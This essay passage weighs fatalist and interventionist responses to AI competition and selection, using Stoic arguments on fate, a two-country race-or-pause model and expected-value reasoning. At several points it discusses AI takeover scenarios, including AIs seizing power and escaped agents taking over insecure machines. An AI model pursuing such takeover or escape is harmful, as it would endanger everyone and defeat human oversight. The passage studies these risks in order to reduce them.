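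People who take different stances would disagree most about international agreements. They would all support alignment research, but of different kinds. A fatalist would want ways to catch dangerous behaviour in the agents that companies use now. Someone who hopes to shape the starting conditions would want research on whether good traits survive many generations of models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

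Alignment would not be enough for an interventionist. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel argues that AI may offer humanity a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future, and that people could miss that chance even if every AI did roughly what its user wanted. He compares this to the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. Anyone who thought solving alignment would almost guarantee human control should therefore give more weight to research on coordination.

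### Why a fatalist would still want to prevent a takeover

Fatalism about selection is a claim about the long run. A small advantage in growth can take centuries to change which agents are in the majority, but a sudden AI takeover could kill everyone alive today within a few years. A project that lowered the chance of that outcome by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, and a fatalist has no reason to value those lives less than anyone else does.

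Preventing a takeover makes an evolutionary future more likely. If there is a 20 percent chance that AIs seize power first, and selection is otherwise certain to determine the future, then the chance of an evolutionary future is 80 percent. Halving the chance of a takeover raises it to 90 percent. A fatalist therefore has to prefer an evolutionary future to a takeover to justify preventing one, and most would. Hanson, for example, expects our descendants to be happy. Even a fatalist who expects selection to leave nothing of value in the end can prefer that this happen over centuries, so that billions of people live out their lives first. Someone who expected selection to produce more suffering than happiness would have to weigh the suffering against the lives saved.

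Arguments about slow selection among large populations don't support the stricter fatalist view that competition will cause a takeover no matter what anyone does. That view is a forecast about what a few companies and governments will do over a few years.

### The idle argument

Interventionists can agree that competition is powerful and will probably win, but they reject the inference that effort is useless. Philosophers were already discussing this inference in ancient Greece, and Cicero describes a version called the idle argument in *de Fato*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help, so there is no point in calling one in either case. Cicero remarks that anyone who accepted this argument would do nothing all their life.

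Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything but rejected the idle argument. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If the day of Socrates' death is fated, he will die that day whatever he does. But if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must also be fated to sleep with his wife. In the same way, a patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover.

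O'Keefe (2016), in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom*, explains why the doctor still matters even if a patient's recovery is fated. The treatment causes the recovery, and it can be true that the patient would have died without it, even if the patient was always going to seek it. Similarly, even if it were already certain that countries would agree by 2040 to limit self-copying agents, they might do so only because negotiators had spent years working on the agreement.

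Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus had answered too quickly. If earlier causes fix everything, he argued, then nothing is in our power, including the decision to call a doctor. But fatalists about selection don't usually go that far. They advise others to save, buy insurance or help displaced workers, which would be pointless if choices had no effect.

A fatalist can still say that selection, like the death of Socrates, will happen whatever anyone does, because if one company holds back, another takes its place. Chrysippus's reply doesn't refute this, because the claim is about how companies and countries respond to one another. Assessing it requires evidence about how often and how quickly rivals replace those that hold back, and whether they would still do so under a joint agreement.

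Hildebrandt discusses another version of the argument, framed as a bet that not everything is determined. If everything is determined, people who believe otherwise lose nothing, because they were always going to act as they do. A similar bet that selection among AI agents isn't inevitable does have a cost, because money spent on resisting selection can't also be spent on adapting to it.

### How belief in a race can start one

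Believing that competition is inevitable can also intensify it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms, particularly in the United States and China, use talk of an arms race to argue against regulation. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without imposing European-style rules on developers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) warned that an AI race, or even just talk of one, makes safety precautions less likely.

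Rendall and his co-authors doubt, based on China's public behaviour, that it is racing to build superintelligence. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that the US has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country in a race. But they fear that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

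Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan is not a national policy, though outsiders can't know what the Chinese government is doing in secret.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how two countries might choose between racing and pausing to make their systems safe. Winning safely is worth 1. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both countries lose C. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but a country that pauses may still win.

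Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good (C = 5). In one version of the model, a country that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. Its average result is then as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| It races | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each country does best to copy what it expects the other to do. On these numbers, it should pause unless it thinks its rival is at least 80 percent likely to race. Both countries would be better off if both paused, but they will race if each is confident enough that the other will, so convincing both that a race is inevitable can cause one.

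Beliefs affect this choice only when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Whatever they expect, both countries race below that range and pause above it. Sharing the benefits also helps. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning safely, the upper limit would fall to about 3.9, so with C at 5 both countries would pause even if each expected the other to race.

The model is too simple to predict what governments will do. It has only two players, who each choose once, and it assumes pausing removes all risk of losing control. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited today but may be improving as governments take the danger more seriously. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

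Fear of losing control can also be a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that the US government would want to use the time for safety and that China would not start a war to prevent the United States from winning.

### How much difference effort could make

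Assadi's tractability formula measures how much an effort to address value erosion would reduce its risk. He suspects that the reduction is smaller than for more acute risks, because value erosion is most likely under the theories of history in which decision-makers have the least influence.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. On the first, competition determines nearly everything, value erosion is 90 percent likely, and effort makes no difference. On the second, leaders' choices matter, value erosion is 20 percent likely, and effort could lower this to 18 percent. The overall risk of value erosion is 55 percent, and effort lowers it by one percentage point, to 54 percent. If effort could lower the risk of a sudden takeover from 10 percent to 8 percent, working to prevent a takeover would do more good, provided the two outcomes were equally bad.

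This is a good reason not to choose a problem just because it is likely. But someone deciding what to work on needs to know what one more researcher would add, and the formula describes only what everyone could achieve together. If hardly anyone works on value erosion, the first few researchers might discover something unusually useful. The formula also leaves out how bad each outcome would be. Reducing the risk of permanent harm by one percentage point could matter more than reducing the risk of recoverable harm by two.

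### Deciding under doubt

Even someone who strongly suspects that selection can't be stopped may have reason to resist it. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that selection is unstoppable, and that in the other 10 percent of cases an effort to stop it changes the outcome once in 1,000. The chance that the effort makes a difference is

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. If adapting brings a certain gain, intervening does more good on average only if the better outcome is worth more than 10,000 times that gain. For example, if adapting would save 100 lives, the better outcome would have to be worth more than a million lives. An outcome that determined whether eight billion people lived or died would easily pass this test.

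A 1 in 1,000 chance might be realistic for a government or a large movement, but one researcher's chance would be much smaller. If it were 1 in 100 million, the better outcome would have to be worth a billion times the gain from adapting, or 100 billion lives in this example. That is more people than are alive today, so the case for intervening would depend on how much the researcher cared about future generations.

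A commenter on Garfinkel's post suggests that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping this transition is humanity's first and last chance to gain control itself. This claim may well be false, but the commenter thinks it would matter enough, if true, that people could justify basing most AI risk work on it.

Such figures are fragile because nobody can measure the probabilities. Someone who moves from 90 to 99 percent confidence that selection is unstoppable needs the stakes to be ten times higher, and few people could say which figure better describes their view.

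Garfinkel quotes a passage arguing that when an analysis gives a tiny probability, the chance of a hidden flaw in the analysis may be much larger than that probability. Suppose someone calculates that an effort has a 1 in a million chance of success, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possible error.

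Mistaken assumptions can also hide the harm an intervention would do. A campaign for global controls might help to create a tyranny, or a careful country might pause and let a reckless one win. In the example with 90 percent confidence, the effort helps in 1 case out of 10,000. If it did equal harm in only 1 of every 9,000 cases where selection was unstoppable, the harm would cancel the benefit, however high the stakes. So before joining an effort to intervene, a person needs some reason other than the size of the stakes to think it is more likely to help than to harm.

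### Delay and open options

A delay can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing in the end. Suppose waiting a year before building much more capable AI would lower the chance of everyone dying in a takeover from 10 percent to 9 percent. That would save 80 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die every year, and if the new AI would have prevented half of those deaths, waiting would lead to 30 million deaths. On these invented numbers the delay is worthwhile, and it would be for any reduction in risk of at least 0.4 percentage points.

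A fatalist can accept this calculation, because it counts only people alive today, and would also value extra years in which people could save money or train for other work. An interventionist would value the same years as a chance to find a way to restrain selection. A year that companies spent only on making their models more capable would help much less.

Waiting is also useful when a choice can't be reversed. Suppose a permanent rule about copying AI agents is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. The average benefit of adopting it now is zero. If ten years of research would show which result to expect, people could adopt the rule only if it was good, and the average benefit would be 50 units. Even if the delay did 10 units of harm, the average net benefit would be 40 units.

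Garfinkel gives a reason to expect research to be useful here. He suggests that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival and think it has about a 10 percent chance of being real, much greater clarity would reduce their worry in about nine cases out of ten. People stay worried about misaligned AI partly because the risk is so hard to analyse. He doesn't conclude that they are wrong to work on it, since clarity might also make them much more worried.

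Keeping options open can require acting early. A company that withholds a model's parameters today can publish them next year, but it can't take them back once thousands of people have copied them. Governments may likewise find it easier to limit copying before large industries depend on it. Someone who wants to keep options open may therefore support early limits that expire on a set date unless legislators renew them. Such limits also reduce the danger of lock-in.

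### Work that does well on every view

Some projects are useful whether or not anyone can stop selection. Better tools for inspecting AI agents would help developers find dangerous ones before a takeover. They would also help courts decide who is responsible for an agent's crimes, and let rival countries check whether the other side is keeping an agreement. A government could misuse the same tools to look for dissent, so it matters who controls them.

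Defensive technology also appeals to people with very different forecasts. Rendall and his co-authors expect restrictions on superintelligence to get harder to enforce, because better algorithms will let people build it on widely available hardware. They think steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible, but they leave open how to do it. Repairing weaknesses in hospital and power-station software, for instance, would help now and would leave escaped agents fewer machines to take over. But an AI that finds such weaknesses can also help attackers, so defenders have to make the repairs before attackers exploit the weaknesses.

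Support for people who lose their jobs is valuable in itself, and it might make restraint easier. Voters who can live without their next wage may be less afraid of regulations that slow growth. Governments could also fund research into whether AIs can suffer, because every view in the table gives some weight to digital minds and nobody yet knows how much weight they should get.

A race for national dominance compares poorly. It gives fatalists less time to help people, makes shared laws harder to maintain, and leaves developers less time to choose good starting conditions. Interventionists would lose the most, because a country that expects to win has little reason to sign an agreement.
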